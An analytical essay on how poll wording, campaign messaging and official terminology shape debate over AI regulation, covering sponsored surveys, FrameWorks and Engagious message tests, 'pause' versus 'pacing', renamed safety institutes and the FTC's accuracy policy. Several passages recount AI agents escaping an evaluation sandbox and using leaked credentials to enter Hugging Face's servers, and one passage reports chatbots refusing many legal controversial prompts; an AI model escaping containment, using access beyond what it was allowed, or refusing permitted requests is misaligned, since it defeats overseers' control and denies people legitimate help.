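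In an earlier poll, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, voters in states with competitive Senate races chose guardrails over no regulation by 81 per cent to 6. This suggests that the answer is stable, but any bias in the wording probably affected both polls.

### Worries about censorship

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) campaigns for free speech. Its *National Speech Index* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in January how concerned they were that officials could use "laws restricting AI-generated content" to "suppress criticism of elected officials". About 74 per cent were at least somewhat concerned.

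People usually say they are worried when a poll question names an abuse and asks whether it worries them. The day after FIRE's survey ended, the Napolitan News Service asked registered voters how worried they were about "free speech being used to spread disinformation and fake news". In its *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), 79 per cent were at least somewhat worried. That result looks like public support for more restrictions, although FIRE's looked like support for fewer.

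FIRE also asked people how often in the past month they had "possibly censored" their own words, and about one in five said at least a couple of times a week. In the published results, this question comes immediately before the AI questions, and the text of the First Amendment comes earlier still. If people answered in that order, they were already thinking about censorship when they reached the AI questions, much as the voters polled by the AI Policy Institute were already thinking about bioweapons.

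In an earlier survey, in May 2025, FIRE asked 2,005 registered voters about AI in political messaging. According to FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), 47 per cent put protecting free speech ahead of stopping deceptive content, and 37 per cent chose the reverse. Yet 60 per cent thought sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it did. That is hard to reconcile with the headline of FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics*, which adds that Americans are "more worried about government censorship".

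FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of voters in the same survey agreed that free speech should be the government's main priority in AI law, and 74 per cent agreed that protecting people from misinformation matters more than protecting free speech. These figures add up to 151 per cent, so at least 51 per cent of voters must have agreed with both statements, although they conflict. People often agree with any reasonable statement they are shown, and a pollster who offered only one of these would have found a clear majority for it.

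A sponsor can also choose which answers count as concern. FIRE's articles variously report that 81, 69 or 45 per cent of voters were concerned that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content. The 45 per cent figure counts only people who were "very" or "extremely" concerned, and the 69 per cent figure adds those who were "moderately" concerned.

The FIRE and AI Policy Institute polls are compatible because they asked about different things. FIRE asked about laws on political content that people make with AI, while the AI Policy Institute asked about models that might help to build weapons. Someone who distrusts rules on political content but wants strict rules on such models could give both sponsors the answer they hoped for.

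### One national policy or fifty

Two polls from November 2025 seem to conflict more directly, because both concern whether states should regulate AI. One is the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an industry group that wants a single national standard. In it, 71 per cent of registered voters preferred "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and 29 per cent preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no option to answer "unsure". The pollster then gave them a series of statements, most of which favoured a national standard, and asked again. This time 75 per cent chose the national policy, and TechNet used that figure in the headline of its *New Poll* (2025).

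The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes efforts to stop states from regulating AI, asked voters whether they wanted Congress to use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". In its *Poll*, 57 per cent were against this, 19 per cent were for it and 24 per cent were unsure. Some opponents may have objected to the use of a military bill, or to the word "block", more than to a national policy.

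A voter could want one national policy but still want to let states regulate until Congress passes a law. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters that position as a third option, half chose it, while 20 per cent would let states set their own rules with no such limit and 16 per cent would bar states from regulating.

TechNet's summary also changes the meaning of one result by leaving out the word "national". It reports that 68 per cent think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but voters had agreed that these authorities should not set "national security standards". Someone who agrees with that may still be happy for Ohio to require chatbots to protect children.

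Morning Consult conducted TechNet's poll, FIRE's election survey and a poll for the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies. In TechNet's poll, 55 per cent were optimistic that AI tools would improve their lives. A month later, in the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69 per cent agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. The same person could hold both views, and each client had asked about the aspect of AI that suited its case.

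### When rules have a cost

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, surveyed people about what they would give up for the AI rules they want. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 2,036 people took part between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Respondents first rated 20 principles, then considered some of them with a trade-off attached, and finally chose between conflicting principles.

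According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 87 per cent of respondents still considered it important to hold companies accountable for harm "even if this creates liability risks for companies". This is a weak test of support, because companies would bear the liability, not the respondents. In the same survey, 83 per cent wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, until its risks are better understood. But support weakened when the question involved giving up full American control. Only 49 per cent preferred international coordination on AGI, while 41 per cent preferred full American control. Even on child safety, the most popular principle, people were divided when they had to choose between checking products before launch and releasing them sooner with continued monitoring.

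Not every survey finds majority support for slowing AI. In *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Claire Short and Stephen Casper asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals. Overall, 75 per cent of responses were supportive, but support ranged from 91 per cent for labelling AI content to 38 per cent for slowing the overall pace of AI development.

Other surveys fall in between. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports its own 2023 result and one from the AI Policy Institute. The Future of Life Institute, which published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

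| Survey | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short and Casper | Slowing the overall pace of AI development | 38% |
| AIMS | The view that AI development is too fast | 49% |
| AI Policy Institute, as reported with AIMS | Slowing AI down (8% would speed it up) | 72% |
| Future of Life Institute | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
| Fathom | Slowing AGI until its risks are better understood | 83% |

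The wording that drew the most support gives a reason for slowing down and a condition for stopping, and it applies only to the most powerful AI. The wording that drew the least could include the tools people use at work. The Future of Life Institute's phrase combines two policies, so we can't tell from the responses how many people want AI development to be slow and how many only want it regulated.

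### What people want chatbots to withhold

Few of these polls cover what developers train models to refuse. An October 2024 survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, came closer. It found strong support for governments and technology companies restricting generative AI (The Future of Free Speech, 2025). Respondents were more willing to accept no regulation, or regulation by the companies alone, for social media than for generative AI.

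Jacob Mchangama, who directs the group that sponsored the survey, reports the results in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. In every country, fewer than half of people supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38 per cent anywhere approved of deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings) of politicians. Mchangama regrets these results and fears that "strict guardrails" will become a means of censorship. There is some reason to trust results that disappoint their sponsor, although a question about insults and deepfakes invites disapproval. People might be more permissive about a chatbot that explains both sides of a dispute over transgender athletes, the sort of request Mchangama's group used to test chatbots. The chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of the group's prompts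 on controversial but legal subjects in 2024, and about 25 per cent a year later.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important four features were when choosing an AI service. They avoided the words "censorship" and "guardrails", and described safety, for example, as measures to "prevent the AI from generating or promoting illegal, dangerous, or harmful content".

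| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values through an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in both countries care more about stopping dangerous content than about having a model promote an ideal society, so they distinguish between kinds of training that the word "censorship" covers. Germans rated promoting an ideal society about as low as Americans did, even though news coverage only weeks before of Gemini's images of multiracial Nazi soldiers might have made Americans warier of it.

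People who felt more strongly about free speech also rated safety slightly higher, whereas in earlier research on social media such people tended to resist moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not regard a model's output as speech in the same sense as a person's. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost anything, including both free speech and safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also never asked respondents to give up information in return for safety.

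### The same headline, two opinions about censorship

On social media, people write the disputed words, and Americans disagree about what counts as censorship. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed false news headlines to 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. One claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate within hours of signing it. Each participant saw one headline that suited their party and one that suited the other, each with a note that fact-checkers had found it false.

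Democrats wanted the company to remove the headline in 69 per cent of cases and considered removal censorship in 29 per cent. For Republicans, the figures were 34 and 65 per cent. The gap was much the same among people who accepted that the headline was false, so disagreement about facts doesn't explain it. Simple party loyalty doesn't explain it either. Republicans were no keener to keep a falsehood that helped their own side, while Democrats were somewhat less willing to remove one that helped theirs (64 per cent, against 75).

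Appel and colleagues offer two explanations for why Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether removing false claims is censorship, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. People with different values may join different parties, or people may adopt the views of their party's leaders, and Republican leaders had been calling such removals censorship for years. In either case, people asked in a poll whether they worry about "AI censorship" would interpret the question differently. A Republican might think of the removal of a false claim, which many Democrats would not consider censorship.

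### What a gap between two polls can show

When two polls disagree, the sponsors have usually changed the sample, the date and the question together. Chance is the easiest explanation to check. For two random samples of n₁ and n₂ people, with shares p₁ and p₂, the margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Fathom found 83 per cent support for slowing AGI, while Short and Casper found 38 per cent support for slowing AI. The gap is 45 points and the margin of error is about 6, so although neither sample was strictly random, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The sample probably doesn't explain it either. Short and Casper polled three states that usually vote Democratic, and liberals in their survey supported rules more than conservatives did, so their choice of states probably raised support. The dates could explain the gap only if opinion had shifted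 enormously in under a year. Wording is the most likely cause, though nobody has tested the two questions side by side. This reasoning wouldn't work for a gap of five or ten points, which any of these differences could produce.

Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. When the AI Policy Institute asked about building data centres locally, 57 per cent preferred a ban over allowing data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent preferred the same ban over allowing them with "AI guardrails". The sample, the date and the description of the ban were identical. However, the guardrails could include safety requirements and retraining for workers, so the 19-point difference may reflect what voters were promised more than the word "guardrails".

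Pollsters can measure change over time by repeating a question exactly. In the Napolitan series, the share of voters worried about free speech spreading disinformation rose from 64 per cent in April 2022 to 77 per cent a year later, and has stayed between 73 and 79 per cent since. Pollsters can also reduce a sponsor's influence by having both sides check the arguments. The University of Maryland did this before a poll in which 74 per cent of Americans supported a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

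Polls with no campaign behind them also find majorities for more regulation. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Such results make it hard to argue that sponsors created the majority through wording, but they don't measure how much the word "guardrails" adds to it. To measure that, a pollster would have to show half the sample "Regulatory guardrails" and the other half "Mandatory standards", with the same description under each. The AI Policy Institute uses the two phrases interchangeably in its report, but apparently did not test whether voters treat them as interchangeable.

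## Which words did advocates choose on purpose, and how did they test them?

Campaigners test messages to find out what would change people's minds, and some publish what they tried. Governments that rename an AI body usually announce a reason. Without such evidence, it is easy to mistake habitual wording for a deliberate choice. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 documents on safety from three AI companies and found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments but left it unclear who would answer for a failure. This vagueness suits the companies, but it could come from cautious lawyers as easily as from a strategy.

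### Engagious and the Hugging Face incident

Engagious is an American firm that tests messages on focus groups. In July and August 2026, it played scripts about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. Discussion afterwards helps to explain those reactions.

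Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four steps. The script begins with problems that people already recognise, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then describes a recent incident in which AI agents attacked a company. The third step covers future catastrophes, caused by people using AI or by AI on its own. The last step presents remedies, including tests by the Department of Energy, a duty to report incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on chips.

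In the first round, in late July, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. To make catastrophe seem plausible, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the two rounds, details of a real incident became public. During an evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model had got out of their closed environment and used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that people needed an example of actual harm before they would take the larger risks seriously.

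That conclusion is plausible, but the test can't isolate the incident's effect because Engagious also changed other wording. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The new script included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious names no client and gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so outsiders can't judge how large "sizable" was.

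The result is also weak evidence about metaphor, because someone who learns that AI agents broke into a company's servers has learned a fact that gives them reason to be more worried. The finding about wording is that conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures. Engagious describes its script as an argument for "safety guardrails", but does not report testing that phrase against another.

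Engagious also tested an opposing, "techno-optimistic" script and found its arguments weak. Participants doubted its promises of longer lives and more food, and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Some conservative men raised another argument themselves, that American rules would not bind China. A campaign against regulation would probably lead with that argument, but it is not among those Engagious lists.

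### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on language, has published a much fuller test. It began the wider project with the MacArthur Foundation (FrameWorks Institute, 2021). Its aim was openly political: to find wording that would help people see how AI can reproduce social inequality and why governments should regulate it.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports research with 8,255 people. It dates the research from December 2022 to August 2024, but dates the first survey to July 2022. The researchers started with short interviews, in which they tried seven metaphors for biased AI: an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts a groove. In focus groups, they tried appeals to values such as fairness, civil rights, human rights and justice.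 They then tested 32 messages in three survey experiments with 7,867 people, including new metaphors of an echo, shredded paper and data mining. Each participant either read one message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions.

The institute recommends "echo" and "amplify". The table gives the differences it published for them.

| Message | Belief | Difference from people who read nothing | Statistically significant? |
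|---|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% | No |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% | Yes |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99% | Yes |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% | Only by a looser standard |

The echo metaphor worked only when the message also said that a powerful few control society while "the rest of us have very little". That is a political claim, and people can accept or reject it without thinking of echoes. To show what the metaphor added, the experiments needed a comparison message that made the same claim literally. The comparison group read nothing, so the differences between groups could also come from the message's definition of AI or its explanation of where bias comes from.

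The results are also uncertain. About 225 people per message is enough to reliably detect only an effect (d) of about 0.26 or more, over six times the average that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical words. The last survey compared 14 messages with no message on at least five sets of questions, making at least 70 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of 70 would look significant even if no message had any effect, and the institute describes no correction for this.

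The researchers asked about policy, including independent audits and a new federal agency for AI, but the differences they published all concern beliefs about what AI is and does. As in the wider research on metaphor, changing what people believe does not necessarily change what they want the government to do.

FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to use "echo" as a verb and to make clear that society is the source of the sound, because people might otherwise blame individual programmers. Its August toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), gives them a sentence to copy, in which AI "turns up the volume" on bias. Both metaphors fit pretraining well enough, since a model does learn patterns from its data. But they leave out safety training, in which a developer can correct some of those patterns or overcorrect them, as happened with Gemini's pictures of the American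 founders.

### Should campaigners frighten people?

Engagious and the FrameWorks Institute both want to build support for regulation, but their advice on fear conflicts. Engagious looked for a way to make catastrophe believable. The FrameWorks Institute recommends saying that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", partly because this calmed people who thought AI might take over. It argues that people can focus on what they can control when those fears are in the background.

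Its chief executive, Kendall-Taylor (2026), applied this advice to the Hugging Face incident in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, complaining that policymakers talked about the "rogue agents" as if they had come out of *Terminator 2*. Kendall-Taylor argues that if people think of the software as a villain, they will look for ways to keep it out or punish it, and forget to regulate the companies that built it. Kendall-Taylor would rather call AI a product made by people, and also objects to language that makes AI seem unstoppable, such as a senator's comparison of the Senate to a glacier and AI's risks to a rushing stream.

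"Product" is a useful word because people know that governments regulate products. But Engagious' participants heard the incident described as an escape, thought of killer robots, and still supported rules for companies, perhaps because the script had offered them those rules. The reassurance about consciousness is also weaker than it sounds, because whether people can control software doesn't depend on whether it is aware of anything. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers, for example, could do so whether or not they had feelings.

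Other campaigners have moved away from talk of extinction for practical reasons. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a strategy paper written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting movement, and that people are more concerned about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. Extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

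Stated willingness is a poor guide to action. Battiston and colleagues found that few of the people who said they would sign a petition did so. Campaigners who believe that extinction is the main danger may also end up with a movement that wants laws about jobs if they recruit people by talking about jobs. Engagious' script deals with this by starting with everyday problems and reaching catastrophe later, so listeners at least hear about the campaign's main concern.

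### "Pause", "slow down" and "pace"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a "pause" on giant AI experiments. The word predictably suggested a complete stop, and within days the institute had to explain it. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that it wanted companies to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months, but not to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

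By the summer of 2026 some of the companies themselves were discussing whether to slow down.

| Date | Who | Wording | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "Pause" | No training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | "Slow or temporarily pause" | The world would have the option of doing either |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | "Deliberately pace" | Governments would develop the tools to control the speed later |
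| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | "Pacing" | Capabilities would improve more slowly, but training would continue |

In June, Anthropic still used the word "pause". A blogger who quoted the company in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) thought a pause would be "pretty convenient" for a company already taking in billions of dollars. The word does not appear in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by more than a thousand AI company employees and endorsed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

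In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of "pacing" over "pause, slowdown or shutdown" as one of the moves that made the statement easy to sign. The signatories' comments support this. One OpenAI employee signed while opposing any stop, another wanted companies to coordinate a slowdown, and a third thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, called "pace" a "weasel-word" and would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence but thought the statement would have lost many signatures if it had used "stop".

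The word "pace" may well have helped the new statement attract signatures, but the statement had other advantages over the 2023 letter. It asked for preparation instead of immediate action, and it appeared shortly after the Hugging Face incident became public. No published experiment cited here compares "pace" with "pause", so nobody can say how many people signed because of the word.

The clearest evidence of a deliberate choice is how Anthropic's chief executive defined "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and that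 studying them for that purpose would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that the industry must slow down.

The three terms differ in how much they commit a speaker to. A pause stops development for a time, slowing down reduces its speed, and pacing only implies that somebody chooses the speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says pacing could even mean going faster when security is good enough. Leicht prefers pacing to a pause but warns that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Opponents can therefore accuse supporters of pacing of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

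People who want a pause have criticized the vagueness of "pace" by asking for numbers. Amodei's second essay gave one, saying Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Like Bengio's similar image of a foggy mountain road, the comparison persuades only people who already believe the danger is there. But the demand for a number is fair, because people know what speed to expect from a "pause", while a promise to "pace" commits a company to nothing until it says how fast it will go.

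Some campaigners also find the word "pause" useful because it is drastic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes an international pause as the whole point of the movement. A group with "pause" in its name can't easily switch to a milder word, even if doing so would recruit more people.

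Advocates cannot control how journalists reword their proposals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) appeared within days of the July statement. It called the proposal a slowdown, described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", and said it was too risky for any single lab to "pull the brake alone". The signatories had avoided the word "pause", but readers who learned of the proposal from this article would probably not have noticed.

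### Governments rename their institutes

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the government for explicitly excluding bias. Other critics suspected that Britain wanted to please the Trump administration, since the announcement came three days after Vance's speech in Paris.

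Some researchers distinguish safety from security in a way that makes the change of name look substantial. De and colleagues quote a definition in which security is protection from deliberate threats, such as an adversary, and safety is protection from situations likely to cause harm. By that definition, a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a virus is a security problem, and a model that misbehaves without anyone's bad intentions is a safety problem. Yet the British institute still studies how people might lose control of AI systems, so the new name describes its work less well than the old one did. The exception is bias, where the government announced a change of scope along with the new name, so critics could object to more than the wording.

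In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd, because the institute tested models by voluntary agreement and had no power to block them. The new centre still tests models for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but it must also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Critics thought the new name showed that the government cared more about winning than about testing. The added task partly supports them, but the continued testing is evidence against the stronger charge that the government had abandoned safety.

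In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". This change to working documents came three months before the renaming, which suggests that American officials were avoiding the word "safety" as a matter of policy rather than taste.

The White House went further and renamed the whole technology. President Trump had said in July 2025 that he disliked the word "artificial" and wanted a different name. At the United Nations in September 2026, he argued for "super intelligence" by describing a race and saying that whoever wins it "wins", Sinha reports. A week later, an executive order directed federal agencies to use the term for all AI. That November, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change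 the legal definition.

Sinha sees the new name as another broken metaphor, part of a long habit of describing software as a mind. By Sinha's account, the computer scientist John McCarthy deliberately chose the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, the dominant approach of the time. Researchers have argued about machines in terms of human minds ever since.

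The new term's more immediate drawback is that it is easily confused with "superintelligence", which researchers already use for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and which some campaigners want governments to prohibit. The official term "Super Intelligence" now covers even a spam filter. A senator who proposes to ban superintelligence will have to explain that the ban excludes spam filters, and an official who promises to keep Super Intelligence under control may mean only that an agency has bought a reliable chatbot. Trump's stated reasons don't suggest that he intended this confusion, but it makes the campaigners' most alarming word less useful to them.

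### "Doomer", "light touch" and "sandbox"

People who oppose strict rules for AI also have favourite words, and there is evidence that they chose some of them deliberately. In September 2025 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, introduced the Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation Act, a title clearly worded to spell SANDBOX. The bill would let companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules while they try out AI products.

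British financial regulators had popularised the term "regulatory sandbox" a decade earlier, and the European Union's AI law requires member states to set up sandboxes, so the word is not used only by opponents of regulation. It suggests children playing where they can't hurt themselves, but a company that tests a medical chatbot under relaxed rules puts patients at risk as well as itself.

In Cruz's bill, a "sandbox" is a setting where some rules don't apply. Engineers use the word for nearly the opposite, a closed environment that stops software from affecting anything outside it. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers had escaped from this kind of sandbox. A voter who has heard of the escape might find the bill's title less reassuring than Cruz intended.

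Cruz has also argued for a "light touch", pointing to the Clinton administration's decision to leave the early internet mostly to private companies. The phrase describes only how strictly the government would regulate, so people can agree with it without knowing which rules would go. It can also turn from praise into criticism, as it did in Britain, where politicians boasted of light-touch bank regulation until the 2008 financial crisis.

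"Doomer" seems to have spread as an online insult without anyone planning it. Unlike the other two terms, it describes people rather than a policy, so it lets a listener dismiss a warning without considering it. It also groups together people who disagree. Amodei writes that supporting regulation has led to accusations of "doomerism", yet Soares and Häggström think he is far too relaxed about the danger.

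Opponents of regulation test messages. In its November 2025 poll, TechNet asked voters about a national AI policy before and after giving them statements that mostly favoured one. The best-known strategy document of this kind is a 2002 memo on climate, in which the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". The public learned of the advice only through a leak.

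The FrameWorks Institute publishes its research because it exists to advise other campaigners, but a company or political committee that finds an effective phrase has good reason to keep its research private. The number of published tests is therefore a poor measure of which side chooses its words more carefully.

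## Has the language of censorship and distortion entered regulation?

The term "distortion" has entered American AI policy. President Trump and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it, or close equivalents, in two executive orders and a proposed enforcement policy between July 2025 and July 2026. "Censorship" appears mostly in their background passages. None of these texts has so far made it illegal for a private company to train a "woke" chatbot.

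### From purchasing to consumer protection

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles. A model had to be "truth-seeking" when users asked for facts, and its developer could not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users asked for them or could readily see them. The order's opening section criticizes a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race of the American founders, as well as the "suppression or distortion" of facts about race or sex. The FTC's proposal used both nouns a year later.

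In the same order, Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. He justified the rules by saying that the government, as a customer, should not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on speech and technology, oppose nearly everything that came afterwards. But they accept that this order may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose which speech it pays for.

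On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on the order, telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as a model card, which summarises how a developer built and tested a model. The order also let sellers comply by disclosing a model's system prompt. The main practical effect of "truth-seeking" therefore appears to have been new contract terms and documentation.

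On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he made the same accusation against state legislatures. He wrote that Colorado's law on AI discrimination could "force AI models to produce false results", and gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) announced its answer on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote.

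| Date | Text | Characteristic wording | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive Order 14319 | "Sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" | Federal agencies, and sellers through their contracts |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | State laws that require alterations to "truthful outputs" | Federal agencies |
| March 2026 | White House policy framework | AI should not "silence or censor lawful expression" | Nobody; it recommends legislation to Congress |
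| July 2026 | FTC proposal | "Suppression of accuracy"; outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives" | Nobody |

The FTC gave the public until 31 July to comment on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and there has been no sign since that the FTC has finalised, changed or dropped it.

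As the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out, the FTC quoted a White House fact sheet alleging that states such as California and Colorado were considering making companies "censor outputs and insert left-wing ideology". House investigators looking into AI "censorship" had mainly suspected federal officials, but this allegation is against states. The FTC enforces no law against censorship, so its legal argument depends on accusing a company of deceiving its customers.

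### How a hidden aim becomes deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if it is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC's case against Workado is a simple example. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was 53 per cent accurate on ordinary text. Testing showed that the company's claim was false, and buyers of a detector care whether it works. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, counts the case among the FTC's established uses of its powers.

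A slanted chatbot is harder to fit into this scheme, because its developer has probably never explicitly promised that it has no slant. The FTC relies instead on an implied promise. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC holds that companies present their systems as designed to achieve what users ask for and would expect, within the limits of the technology. A user who asks a factual question expects the system to aim at a true answer, so a developer that has secretly trained it to aim at something else has misled the user about the product. The FTC's hypothetical example is a company that trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.

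Gemini's pictures are probably the nearest real case. People who asked for the American founders expected the pictures to look like them. Google had not disclosed that it was also aiming for variety, which a teacher preparing a worksheet, for example, would have wanted to know.

The FTC makes two large exceptions. Ordinary hallucinations do not violate Section 5, because nobody intends them, but a company might violate it by understating how often they happen. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The notice has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough. Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, concludes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that companies can still build a "woke" chatbot if they don't represent it as something else. He reads the legal analysis as covering statements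 about a model, not statements by it.

The implied promise is the weakest step in the FTC's argument. The FTC notes that xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and that Anthropic says Claude is trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that these are different promises, which suggests that customers can tell the products apart. They add that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, observes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The real one concerns a company that exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer service staff.

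ICLE argues that no reasonable consumer could expect perfect accuracy, because the companies themselves say their models don't provide it. OpenAI, for instance, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and the terms for Claude, Gemini and Grok contain similar warnings. That is a good answer to a complaint about errors, but the FTC's complaint is about intentions. A warning that a model makes mistakes would not tell customers if a company were deliberately skewing its answers.

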